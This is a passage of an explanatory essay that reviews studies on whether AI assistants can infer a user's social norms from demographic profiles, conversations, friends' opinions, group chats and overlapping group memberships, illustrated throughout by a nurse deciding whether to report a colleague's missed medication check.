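Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 0.584 to 0.613, and its homogenization rate with a profile was 80.8%. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-72B, also had the highest homogenization rate. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with a stereotype of their group.

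To check that the models were responding to people's categories rather than giving everybody moderate answers, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real rate was higher than chance would explain on all six characteristics.

Most of GPT-5.1's accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer these questions. With no information about a person, it gave everybody the same answers and still scored 0.584. Knowing six facts about the person added 0.029. The scores are also inflated because the questions have scales of different lengths, which alone makes two sets of answers rise and fall together. This effect can be large, as in Wang, where the correlation was 0.822 with all countries and questions pooled but 0.443 for the typical question on its own.

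The profile also gave the person's continent but not their country, the most informative category. Including the country might have helped more.

### What a high homogenization rate means

Zhong and colleagues treat a rate above 50% as a sign of stereotyping. But when only a person's category is known, the best guess is the group's typical answer, so anyone who guesses well will have a high rate.

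If a model's only information about the five nurses is their occupation, no single answer has a lower average error than 5, which misses by 1.6 points. This guess is closer to the typical answer than the nurse's own answer is in four of the five cases, so the homogenization rate is 80%. Almost nobody gives the typical answer to all 55 questions, so over the full set the rate for this kind of guess would be close to 100%, higher than that of any model in the study.

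The model could lower the rate by guessing, for each nurse, the answer of one of the other four, chosen at random. Its guesses would be as varied as real nurses' answers, but they would miss by 2.8 points on average. The human baseline of 50% comes from this kind of substitution, because two people from the same group are equally likely to be the one closer to the typical answers. An assistant that matched the baseline this way would seem to respect people's individuality while making worse guesses about them.

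A model that predicted everybody perfectly would have a rate of zero, because its answers would never be closer to the typical answers than the person's own answers are. But a model can also get a low rate by giving answers that resemble nobody's. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with a profile, 28%, and the lowest accuracy.

Even a good prediction about an individual can count as homogenization. If a nurse's own answer is 8 and the model guesses 7 after talking to her, it is off by only one point, but she counts as homogenized because 7 is closer to 5 than 8 is. This makes another of Zhong and colleagues' results harder to interpret. When they added statements about what each person valued, based on that person's own survey answers, to the profile they gave GPT-5.1, the homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements worked as further clues to the person's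 demographic group. That is possible, but the rate could also rise if the model's guesses became more accurate while staying slightly cautious.

Other results support this interpretation more strongly. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it was given a profile, but it still homogenized 69.4% of people. It can't have moved towards typical answers just because that made its predictions more accurate.

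Zhong and colleagues also compared the differences between groups in the models' answers with the real differences. A model that gave each group its true typical answers would score 1. When given profiles, five of the seven models scored above 1. QwQ-32B scored 1.77, so it made groups look 77% further apart than they are. Exaggerated differences are better evidence of stereotyping than a high homogenization rate, because good guesses based on a category would not exaggerate how groups differ. GPT-5.1 had a high homogenization rate but scored 0.951, so it did not exaggerate the differences.

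A typical answer can be the best available guess and still be poor advice for a particular user. If the assistant tells the nurse that nurses usually settle these matters privately, she can say that her ward doesn't. If it helps her write to her friend without stating that assumption, she may not notice it. A separate question is whether the assumption would wrong her even if it were accurate.

### Conversations in place of profiles

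When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation, homogenization fell for all seven models, including from 80.8% to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. They argue that a short list of categories triggers a stereotype, and that a conversation weakens it because it presents the same facts alongside details about the individual.

But although the answers moved away from the group's typical ones, they didn't become more accurate for the person. GPT-5.1 scored 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investments, both worse than its scores with the profile and with no information. After either kind of conversation, none of the seven models beat the better of its scores from those two conditions.

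This isn't surprising, because GPT-5 wrote the simulated user's messages from the same kind of profile. The messages therefore contained no evidence about the real survey respondent's values beyond what the profile suggested. In one example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks the chatbot to "be straight" about which certificates would raise his pay. The real man might be blunt, but GPT-5 made this detail up. If a model treats it as a clue to his values, its predictions of his answers become more distinctive but no more accurate.

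The instructions also differed between the conditions. With a profile, the model was instructed to tailor its answer to the user's situation. After a conversation, it was instructed to take the user's perspective, and the simulated user added "Assume you are me". Wedgwood and colleagues found that such a change can affect answers considerably, so the wording may account for some of the fall in homogenization.

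Some models homogenized less in longer conversations. When Zhong and colleagues cut the career conversations short for 200 people, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85.1% after one message from the user, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell gradually from 61.6% to 36.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B's hardly changed. The simulated users revealed most of their social categories in their first message, which contained 71% of their demographic words. Real users probably mention their categories less readily.

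Zhong and colleagues also tested four of the models on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the models gave answers further from the group's typical ones after reading the conversation than after reading a profile, so the use of simulated users can't fully explain the fall in homogenization. However, the test measured only how far the answers were from the group's typical ones, not how well they matched the people who had written the messages.

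The comparison therefore doesn't show whether an assistant would learn more about the nurse's norms by talking to her than by reading her profile. A fair test would need people who have had real conversations with an assistant and have also said which norms they live by.

### Cultural norms against personal preferences

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, come closer to testing norms directly. They wrote social situations in which one person's preference conflicts with a local custom. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India wants to start while the food is hot, but guests there often wait for the host. The researchers varied the country, age and gender of both people and asked models whether the guest should follow the custom or their own preference. They mostly tested small models, along with GPT-5.4-mini.

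Country changed the models' choices by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%, which fits the survey evidence that country matters most. Models allowed the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and more often for younger people and women. But Borah and colleagues warn that the models may have learned stereotypes about which countries are strict.

The differences between models were larger than any of these. In one set of tests, models allowed the preference in 0.8% to 34.2% of cases, depending on the model. A user's choice of assistant could therefore affect the advice she gets more than her country does.

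Some models' answers also depended heavily on what the two people in the situation wanted. In one set of tests, Llama allowed the preference 35.4% of the time if only the person acting wanted to depart from the custom, and 75.0% of the time if both people did. That seems sensible. If the host would also like to eat straight away, what guests in India usually do is a poor reason to wait.

Borah and colleagues then showed 63 of the situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians favoured the preference in 42.1% of answers about their own behaviour and 30.0% of answers about what was appropriate. South Africans showed the reverse, with 33.9% and 41.1%. So even a correct account of what people in a country think is appropriate can be a poor guide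 to what they would do.

People agreed least about their own country. About 80% chose the more popular answer when the situation was set in their own country, compared with about 90% for a nearby country and 88% for a distant one. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in groups they know well. The survey's instructions also described one choice as following the local expectation, and people judging an unfamiliar country may have relied on this description. Either way, an assistant that knows only a user's nationality may, like a foreigner, present a custom as settled when people in the country are divided about it.

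The models were also poor at identifying which customs divide people. For each situation, Borah and colleagues measured human agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular option, so a 70–30 split gives 0.7. They ran each model 20 times with different descriptions of the person answering, and measured its agreement with itself in the same way. A model that could identify contested situations should vary its answers most where people's answers vary most. The highest correlation between human agreement and a model's agreement with itself was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Giving a model the participants' country, age and gender didn't reliably help it match how often people chose the preference. It helped Qwen and OLMo but made DeepSeek worse.

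Models were generally better at choosing the majority's answer about what is appropriate than its answer about what people would do themselves. Similarly, the nurse's profession is better evidence of what others expect of her than of what she thinks is right. Homogenization is therefore a much more serious fault when an assistant infers her own view than when it predicts how nurses at another hospital would react to a formal report.

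### What categories add to a person's known values

An assistant that has talked to someone for months may know a good deal about her values. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a person's social categories add to such knowledge. The study used 480 people from 12 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. For each person, a model wrote 14 short summaries, one about demographic characteristics and 13 about values on topics such as religion, migration and trust. A model then read these summaries and filled in the survey as that person.

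The model gave an answer in the right range for 90.78% of the questions. Without the demographic summary, the figure was 90.54%, so the categories added almost nothing. But the model also had summaries of the person's answers to the same questions it was then asked. The test mainly shows that a summary can preserve a person's answers, and that age and education add little once the model has them.

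In a harder test, which is closer to an assistant's position, the researchers left out the summary for one area of values and had the model guess the person's answers in that area from the other 12 areas and the demographic summary. Accuracy was 57.4% with the demographic summary and 54.8% without it, so social categories helped a little even when the model knew a lot about the person's other values. The model also guessed some areas much more accurately than others, with 67.3% accuracy for ethical norms, on which people largely agree, and 46.3% for economic values.

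Suppose the nurse has told the assistant that she is religious, distrusts managers and puts honesty above almost everything. The assistant still can't be sure whether she thinks a missed check should be recorded. Knowing her profession might slightly improve its guess. Once she says she wants the check recorded, the assistant can learn little more about her own view from her profession, though her profession still affects what the regulator expects of her.

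Other studies disagree about how much individual information helps. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted how particular people would answer a survey. A score of 1 meant that a model matched a person's answers as closely as the person did when retaking the survey two weeks later. Models that had read an interview with the person scored 0.83, and models with only demographic information scored 0.74.

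*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study with the opposite result. Accuracy was 0.765 with demographic information alone and 0.757 when the model also had 500 of the person's own survey answers.

The form of the information may explain part of the difference. People can explain themselves in an interview, but a model given a list of 500 answers has to infer what the answers have in common. ExpertIVS offers some support for this. In the harder test, accuracy was 52.1% with a list of separate statements about a person's values and 57.4% with the written summaries. If that is right, an assistant would learn more from asking the nurse why she disliked her last ward than from giving her a long questionnaire about her opinions.

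### Names, dialect and other indirect cues

A model can also guess a user's categories from the way she writes, her name or what she mentions in passing. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that such cues can lead a model to adapt its answers to a stereotype. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to isolate this effect, using pairs of conversations that differ only in small cues, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, and never name the user's race, gender or age. Any systematic difference in the model's replies must then come from the cues.

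The results depend on which cue researchers use to signal a user's social category. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "User is a Black male", and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions about how models treat the same group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found different results across six cues. A developer who has checked that an assistant treats users fairly when their profiles state their race therefore can't assume that it does so when it sees only their names.

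*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also cites research in which models writing as members of a group overused racial markers and culturally coded language. Simulated users may therefore be more stereotyped than real ones, which is another reason to be cautious about the conversations GPT-5 wrote for Zhong and colleagues.

A model may detect a user's social category and still make little use of it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that accept spoken input. They could usually identify a speaker's gender from the voice, but this didn't reliably change which health advice or product they chose. In the health questions, they picked the option meant for women for an average of 82.6% of female speakers, but the option meant for men for only 31.9% of male speakers. They chose similarly when given the questions as text, so they seem mostly to have favoured the women's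 option regardless of who was speaking.

None of these studies used the newest models available at the end of 2026. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later ones may handle both profiles and hints differently. Even a better model could not reliably infer a person's norms from a category alone, because members of a category differ.

Indirect cues also make an assistant's mistakes harder to correct. If the nurse no longer goes to church and finds "Catholic" in her saved profile, she can delete it. But if the assistant has inferred that she is Catholic from her name and a remark about her niece's first communion, she has nothing to delete, and she may never learn why it keeps suggesting that she forgive her friend.

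## Inferring norms from a user's relationships

An assistant could also learn about the nurse from the people around her. Friends tend to think alike, so her friends' views are mainly a clue to what she herself thinks is right. The assistant could also read the ward's group chat to infer what her colleagues expect of one another, and so what they will hold her to.

### Guessing a person's views from their friends' views

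Over four months in 2008, 2,504 people installed a Facebook app that asked yes-or-no questions, mostly about politics. They answered for themselves and guessed how particular friends would answer. Goel, Mason and Watts found in *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks* that friends gave the same answer to the political questions 75% of the time, compared with 63% for random pairs of participants.

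But an assistant that knew nothing about the nurse's friends would guess the most common answer rather than copy a random stranger's. If every question had divided the participants in the same proportions, 63% agreement between random pairs would mean a split of about 75 to 25, because .75² + .25² is about .63. Guessing the majority answer would then be right about 75% of the time, as often as copying a friend. The real questions varied, so the majority answer would have done somewhat worse. Still, a friend's answer seems to add little on questions where most people agree.

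Knowing a friend's views adds more on questions that divide people. Goel and colleagues estimated that typical friends would agree 67% of the time on a question that split the participants evenly. The figure was 73% for close friends who talked about politics and 62% for people who had no friends in common and didn't talk about politics.

An assistant could also combine several friends' answers. If each of three friends matched the nurse 67% of the time, and their mismatches were unrelated, the answer most of them gave would be right about 75% of the time. Friends in the same circle usually resemble each other, so the real gain is probably smaller. The participants were also mostly liberal Americans answering questions about politics, and friends may agree more or less about how to handle a colleague's mistake than they do about politics.

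### What people know about their friends

An assistant will often learn what the nurse's friends think from the nurse, who may be wrong. Participants in the Facebook study thought their friends agreed with them 80% of the time, when the true figure was 75%. On an evenly divided question, the estimated gap was wider, with 78% perceived agreement and 67% actual agreement.

People were especially bad at noticing when their friends disagreed with them. They guessed a friend's answer correctly about 90% of the time when the two agreed, but only 41% of the time when they disagreed. Even close friends who discussed politics guessed correctly in only 46% of disagreements. People did equally badly at spotting disagreement on silly questions, such as whether a friend would rather read minds or fly. They seem to have guessed partly by assuming that friends thought as they did and partly by relying on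 stereotypes of their friends.

These figures give a rough idea of how far to trust a user's account of a friend's views. Before she says anything, the chance that a friend agrees with her on an evenly divided question is 67%. It rises only to about 76% if she says the friend agrees, but falls to about 33% if she says the friend disagrees. So "Ana would be furious if I reported this" should change an assistant's estimate much more than "Ana would back me up".

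Friends also hide disagreement. Cowan and Baldassarri (2018), in *It could turn ugly*, found that Americans keep their political views secret specifically from people they disagree with. If nurses do the same, the colleague who thinks the nurse is wrong about reporting is the least likely to have told her so.

If Bicchieri is right that people act on what they think others expect, the nurse's description of her colleagues is better evidence of what she will do than of how they will react.

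Even someone who knows her friends well can be wrong about the wider group. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015) shows how a behaviour that is rare overall can look common to many people if popular people do it, because they appear in many circles of friends. On a ward of ten nurses, for example, the two most popular might be the only ones who skip checks. If each of the other eight is friends with both of them and with one other colleague, all eight see two of their three friends skipping checks. An assistant that generalised from the friends of one of these eight nurses would overestimate how common skipping is on the ward, but it would still be right about the people whose opinion she probably cares about most.

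### Predicting people from their contacts' posts

If an assistant could read what the nurse's friends write, it would depend less on her account of them. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated how much people's contacts reveal about them. They collected nearly 31 million public posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They estimated how many of a user's words a perfect algorithm could predict, one at a time, from various sets of earlier posts.

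At most about 53% of a user's words could be predicted from the user's own posts. Posts by eight or nine contacts were enough to reach the same limit without the user's own. With an unlimited number of contacts, the extrapolated limit was 60.8% from the contacts alone and 64.0% with the user's own posts added, so contacts alone gave 95% of the accuracy possible in principle.

That overstates how much friends reveal, because much of any post is predictable just from knowing English and the day's news. The limit was already 51.2% with posts by unrelated accounts. Real contacts raised it by 9.6 points, which is still 75% of the 12.8-point difference between unrelated accounts and the maximum.

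These numbers are upper limits, and Bagrow and colleagues didn't build an algorithm that reached them. Predicting someone's next word is also very different from knowing her norms. If all the nurse's friends post about football, she is more likely to type "goal", but we can't infer from that whether she would report a colleague.

The study does suggest which contacts an assistant should pay attention to. Accounts that often mentioned the user were more informative about her, but how often she mentioned them made almost no difference. Contacts who posted eight times a day were about 23% less informative than those who posted once a day. If norms follow the same pattern, a colleague who messages the nurse directly is a better guide than one who posts a lot in the ward chat.

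### Whether friends are alike or influence each other

The nurse and her friend may both keep mistakes quiet because one learned it from the other. Or they may have become friends because both hate paperwork, which also keeps them from reporting mistakes. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the problem with the old question of whether a child would jump off a bridge if a friend did. The child might jump because the friend inspired him. The two might also have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills could lead both to jump. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing.

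Shalizi and Thomas argue that a friend's past behaviour is evidence of the friend's traits, including ones nobody has measured. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so the friend's traits are evidence of the user's traits, which affect what the user does. The friend's behaviour will therefore predict the user's even if neither has influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can't distinguish influence from similarity just by observing people, unless they make strong assumptions or measure the relevant traits.

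Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, tried to measure those traits. They studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after the company launched a mobile service in 2007. In the first period they compared, users with at least one friend on the service were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users. They were about three times as likely to adopt it as users who had the same likelihood of having such a friend, judging by 46 characteristics such as location, type of phone and reading habits.

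Aral and colleagues concluded that influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoption among people with a friend on the service. Shalizi and Thomas point out that unmeasured traits could account for part of that share too. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) support this concern in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*. When they also matched people on preferences inferred from earlier choices, the apparent effect of influence shrank further.

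An assistant can use the friends' behaviour to predict what the nurse will do, whatever the reason she acts like them. When it advises her, the reason matters. If she and her friends are merely similar, their habits are a clue to her own views, much as a demographic profile is, and she would probably handle mistakes the same way on another ward. If she keeps quiet because of what they would think, she might behave quite differently there. The assistant could ask whether she would still keep quiet if her friends changed their minds.

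Closeness may matter too. In the Yahoo study, after matching, people with stronger ties to friends on the service were on average twice as likely to adopt it as people with weaker ties. This fits the idea that people give more weight to those they are close to, although installing a phone app is a much less serious decision than reporting a friend.

When an assistant knows nothing about a user's friends, it may assume that they are like her. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks* (2026) found that social networks generated by language models link similar people even more than real networks do. A model that has to guess who the nurse's friends are might assume that they are also Spanish, Catholic nurses, and then treat what it knows about those categories as knowledge of her friends.

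### Learning a group's norms from its conversation

An assistant could instead try to learn the ward's norms from how its members talk and react to one another. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested whether models can do this in simulated group chats where the other members followed an unstated norm. In one type of chat, students react to their exam results, and the group meets bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios and played the other three or four members. If the tested model broke the norm, the others might respond with an eye-roll emoji, silence, mockery or a direct rebuke. Six models each took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

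The researchers counted a repair if the model apologised, took something back, changed its tone or otherwise backed down within three turns of a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 84.3% of the chats in which the others sanctioned it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%. The four other models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Models repaired 80.4% of the time after a direct rebuke but only 61.4% after mockery. The comparison between rebukes and mockery is approximate, because the sanction often didn't take the form the scenario called for. If it holds, an assistant may miss the ward's disapproval when it comes as a joke.

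A model that apologises whenever somebody sounds annoyed would score well on backing down, even if it didn't understand what it had done wrong. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore tested whether a model that had seen more examples of the norm before first breaking it broke it less often afterwards. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other four models.

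The two strongest models showed some sign of learning, but the correlation was modest and has another possible explanation. If a norm is easy for a model to follow, the model will tend to break it later in the chat, after more examples, and less often from then on. This would produce a negative correlation even if the model had learned nothing from the examples.

The researchers included pairs of opposite norms to see how much compliance depended on the models' usual style. Models complied 99.3% of the time in groups that used informal address but only 64.3% of the time in groups that expected formal address. They also did better in groups where members gave long answers than in groups where members gave short ones. An assistant that fits in with a chatty ward group may therefore be writing in its usual style rather than following the group's norms.

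### When a model looks for the norm

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) uses a simpler test, in which the model reads a simulated chat of 20 to 34 messages and then writes a single message. In the chat, members follow an unstated norm two or three times. Of the 38 scenarios, 22 take place at work. One norm, which a hospital ward might well have, is to mention a similar mistake of one's own before correcting somebody. Another is to name a specific risk before agreeing to a plan.

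The researchers varied the instructions. Each model answered every scenario three times under each set of instructions and passed a scenario if at least two answers followed the norm. The table compares ordinary instructions with instructions that also mentioned that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told a norm may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
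| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

Scores under ordinary instructions are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios in which an earlier Gemini model broke the norm when it hadn't seen any examples. The average of 33.2% therefore doesn't show how often models would follow an ordinary group's norms, many of which match what models already do.

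Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually follow the norm, but often didn't until they were given a hint that there might be one. Asking models to fit in with the group's tone and habits didn't help; the average score was 32.2%. In a separate trial, models told to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern could score close to the maximum. Developers might therefore get better results by having an assistant look for a group's norms as a separate step before it gives advice. For weaker models, a vague hint may do little or make things worse.

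The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 38 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5's 81.6% runs from 68.4% to 92.1%. The scores are also uncertain because a model graded the answers. When the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 85. They judged that 38 of these 100 answers followed the norm, while the model had accepted only 29, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher. The grading model was a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, but the overall pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 did the grading.

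### Telling norms from personal habits

People in a group also have habits that nobody enforces. One of the nurse's colleagues may always write up mistakes in great detail, but that doesn't mean the ward expects it. Wynn and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish these habits from norms.

In their experiment, a small model joined two others to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms, such as ending each message with the invented word "klomble", were deliberately pointless so that models couldn't already know them from training. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more as the discussions went on.

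A memory of earlier discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the norms. It did better when a second model studied those discussions and edited its messages before it sent them. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for two smaller models. The kind of norm mattered too. Adding a symbol or fixed phrase was fairly easy and succeeded 60.8% of the time on average, but using a word an exact number of times succeeded only 17.2% of the time.

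The researchers then gave individual members habits that had no effect on whether the others would cooperate. Setups that followed the norm better also tended to copy more of these habits. In one case, the editing model correctly inferred the norm, which was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, but it also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Copying continued even when the researchers made it a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B as editor, the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the norm both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

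The test may be harder than real life in one respect, because with only two established members, one person's habit appears in half the group. On a ward of twenty, it would stand out as personal. Editors that took into account which messages the group had rejected copied somewhat fewer of these habits. An assistant reading the ward's chat should therefore weigh people's reactions to someone doing things differently more heavily than how often a behaviour appears.

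### From simulated chats to the nurse's ward

None of these three tests checked whether personal bonds held the groups together. Some scenarios describe friends planning a party, but the "friends" are language models with short biographies, no shared past and nothing to lose if they fall out. The tests measure how well models pick up local norms, which strangers in an online fan club can also share. Whether models can recognise a norm that people follow for the sake of a friendship remains untested.

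Most of the norms were also about how to write a message, whereas the nurse needs to know what her colleagues would do about a missed check. One may be a poor guide to the other, since a ward whose members cheerfully insult each other may still be very strict about insulin. In an early experiment, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Social contract AI*, had an assistant learn from simulated players' behaviour how they wanted to divide money. It learned more slowly when an altruistic player used rude language, and what it had learned about money carried over poorly when the players divided grams of medicine instead.

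The assistant would also have a different role from the models in the tests, which had to behave like members of the group. The nurse wants advice about a group that she belongs to and the assistant doesn't. It can tell her what it thinks the norm is and show her the messages it based this on. She could then correct any mistake before it did harm, whereas the models had little chance to get such corrections in the simulated groups. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested, since Claude Fable 5 was far ahead of most of the others.

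### What an assistant can see of a user's relationships

An assistant may learn about the nurse's colleagues from what she tells it, notes it keeps between conversations, a group chat it takes part in, or emails and messages she connects to it. The sources available depend on the product and her settings.

A user's own account of her relationships can include things nobody writes down, such as who stopped having lunch with whom after the last incident report. But she probably overestimates how much her friends agree with her. Saved notes have the same weakness, and they also go out of date.

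In a group chat, the assistant can see how people react to one another, but colleagues who know it is there may write more carefully and discuss a drug error somewhere else. Private messages are probably more candid, but her friends never agreed to let an assistant read them. Neither source includes in-person reactions, such as a look somebody gave her at the nurses' station. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a message without replies could mean that the ward disapproves or that it was a busy night.

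Suppose a colleague wrote in the ward chat that he had forgotten the second check on a dose but had "sorted it", and three people replied with a thumbs-up. They may have meant to approve of his discretion, thank him for owning up, or just show they had read the message. The assistant can't tell which from the chat, but it can show the nurse the exchange and ask what happened on the next shift.

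## Users who belong to several groups

The ward is only one of the nurse's groups. She may also sing in her parish choir, climb with a club at weekends and have Sunday lunch with her husband's family. An assistant that had learned the ward's norms perfectly would still need to know when they apply to her, and what to do when the choir or the family expects something else.

### A combination few people share

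The sociologist Georg Simmel saw a person's groups as a system of co-ordinates, as Spykman explains in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*. Each new group fixes the person's place in society more exactly and makes it less likely that anyone else belongs to all the same groups.

The number of people who share all of a user's groups falls quickly as groups are added. In a hypothetical city of 500,000 adults, one in 50 is a nurse, one in 100 sings in a choir and one in 200 belongs to a climbing club. If the memberships are unrelated, about 100 of the city's 10,000 nurses sing in a choir, and the expected number who also climb is 0.5. A nurse who does both may well be the only one. Real memberships are related, since colleagues recruit each other into choirs, but the number would still be small.

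Nested groups narrow down who a user is much less. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* gives the example of a nation, a social class within it and a subdivision of that class, a combination that many people can share. In a demographic profile that lists "Spanish, European, Catholic, Christian", "European" and "Christian" add almost nothing to the other two entries.

*The Duality of Persons and Groups* (Breiger, 1974) expresses Simmel's idea as arithmetic. Each row of a table is a person, each column is a group, and each entry is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 if not. Multiplying two people's rows entry by entry and adding the products gives the number of groups they share. If the columns are ward, choir and climbing club, the nurse's row is 1, 1, 1. Her colleague Ana, who sings but doesn't climb, has 1, 1, 0, so they share 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 groups. The friend who skipped the check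 has 1, 0, 0 and shares only the ward with the nurse. She may still be much closer to him than to Ana, and Breiger accordingly treats shared membership and personal relationships as different kinds of tie.

Some shared memberships are better evidence of a relationship than others. Breiger reanalysed a 1941 study that recorded which of 18 women attended each of 14 social events. Of the 153 possible pairs of women, 139 had been at an event together, so attendance hardly distinguished friends from acquaintances. He removed the four events that shared guests with every other event. Only 30% of pairs were still connected, and these connections showed the two cliques that earlier researchers had found by laborious sorting, each with one extra woman. Similarly, an assistant would learn little about the nurse's friendships from who attends the hospital's Christmas party, and more from who shares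 her lift to work.

### How people combine their memberships

People also differ in how much they think their own groups overlap. In *Social Identity Complexity*, Roccas and Brewer use this perceived overlap to define how complex a person's social identity is. The nurse has a simple identity if she thinks of her colleagues, fellow Catholics and neighbours as mostly the same people, and a complex one if she thinks of them as mostly different people and accepts that.

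Roccas and Brewer's "Social Identity Complexity" describes four ways people combine their group memberships. A Catholic nurse who uses intersection thinks of "us" as Catholic nurses only. With dominance, one membership comes first, so "us" might be all nurses, and being Catholic is just a fact about her. With compartmentalization, she is a nurse at work and a Catholic at church, and seldom thinks of herself as both at once. With merger, "us" includes every nurse and every Catholic. If the people she counts as "us" are also the people whose approval she cares about, an assistant could infer four different audiences from the same profile.

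Several studies link complex identities to tolerance of outsiders. Roccas and Brewer reported this link in their initial studies, as well as evidence that stress affects complexity. *Social Identity Complexity* (Miller, Brewer and Arbuckle, 2009) describes earlier research that linked complexity to warmer feelings towards other racial groups. Schmid, Hewstone and colleagues (2009) surveyed people in Northern Ireland and found that those who had more contact with other groups tended to have more complex identities.

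The link may be real but very weak. *Social identity complexity mitigates outgroup derogation in moral judgment* (Loustau, Padilla Fong and Young, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,215 Americans judged wrongdoers from the opposing political camp. Participants first estimated how many members of each of their groups (party, religion, race and one other of their choice) also belonged to the others. Then they read about offences such as a campus riot that did $100,000 of damage, or charity organisers spending donations on their own holidays.

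In the first study, people who saw less overlap between their party and their other groups judged the offenders less harshly, with a standardised coefficient of −0.11. Squaring that coefficient suggests that perceived overlap accounted for about 1% of the variation in judgements. In the next two studies the coefficient was −0.05. Complexity did not reliably predict how people judged offenders from their own party. Participants with more complex identities also reported less contact with the other party, and less pleasant contact, the reverse of the Northern Irish result. Loustau and colleagues suggest that the coming presidential election may explain this. Because they measured complexity rather than changing it, some other difference between people could explain all these results.

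An assistant therefore shouldn't conclude that a nurse who belongs to varied groups will be forgiving, least of all towards a colleague. It can learn more of practical use from how much her groups overlap. LSU's teaching page *Georg Simmel's Theory of Intersecting Social Circles* notes that where circles overlap a lot, people's roles reinforce one another and there may be pressure to conform. If half the ward sings in her choir, she will face the same people at Tuesday's rehearsal after a quarrel about the missed check. A choir with nobody from the ward would give her somewhere to go among people who haven't heard about it.

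### What brings one membership to the fore

When the nurse makes a decision, one of her groups usually matters most, and which one depends on where she is, who is watching and what she is doing.

In one version of this, which psychologists call frame switching, people who know two cultures interpret a situation through whichever culture their surroundings bring to mind. That may be why Chinese symbols made the Hong Kong students mentioned earlier more cooperative, though only with friends. The symbols seem to have brought Chinese norms to mind, and whether those norms made a difference depended on who the other player was. An assistant that knew only that a student was from Hong Kong would have missed the influence of both the symbols and the relationship.

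According to Brewer's theory of optimal distinctiveness, the identity a person feels most strongly also depends on who else is present. At a nursing conference, being a nurse doesn't set anyone apart, so a nurse may feel more like a member of her own hospital. In a meeting with six surgeons, she will probably feel very much like a nurse.

People may need to be reminded of a broad group they belong to before it influences them, even when a narrower group needs no reminder. Stone and Crisp (2007), in *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation*, asked 85 British students how strongly they identified as British and as European. The students then read a paragraph suggesting that the British should drop their special status and call themselves European, and rated how they would feel about working in mainly British or mainly French teams. Students who identified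 more strongly as British favoured the British more (β = .43), and those who identified more strongly as European favoured them less (β = −.39). For someone who identified strongly as both, the two attachments would have had opposite effects of about equal size.

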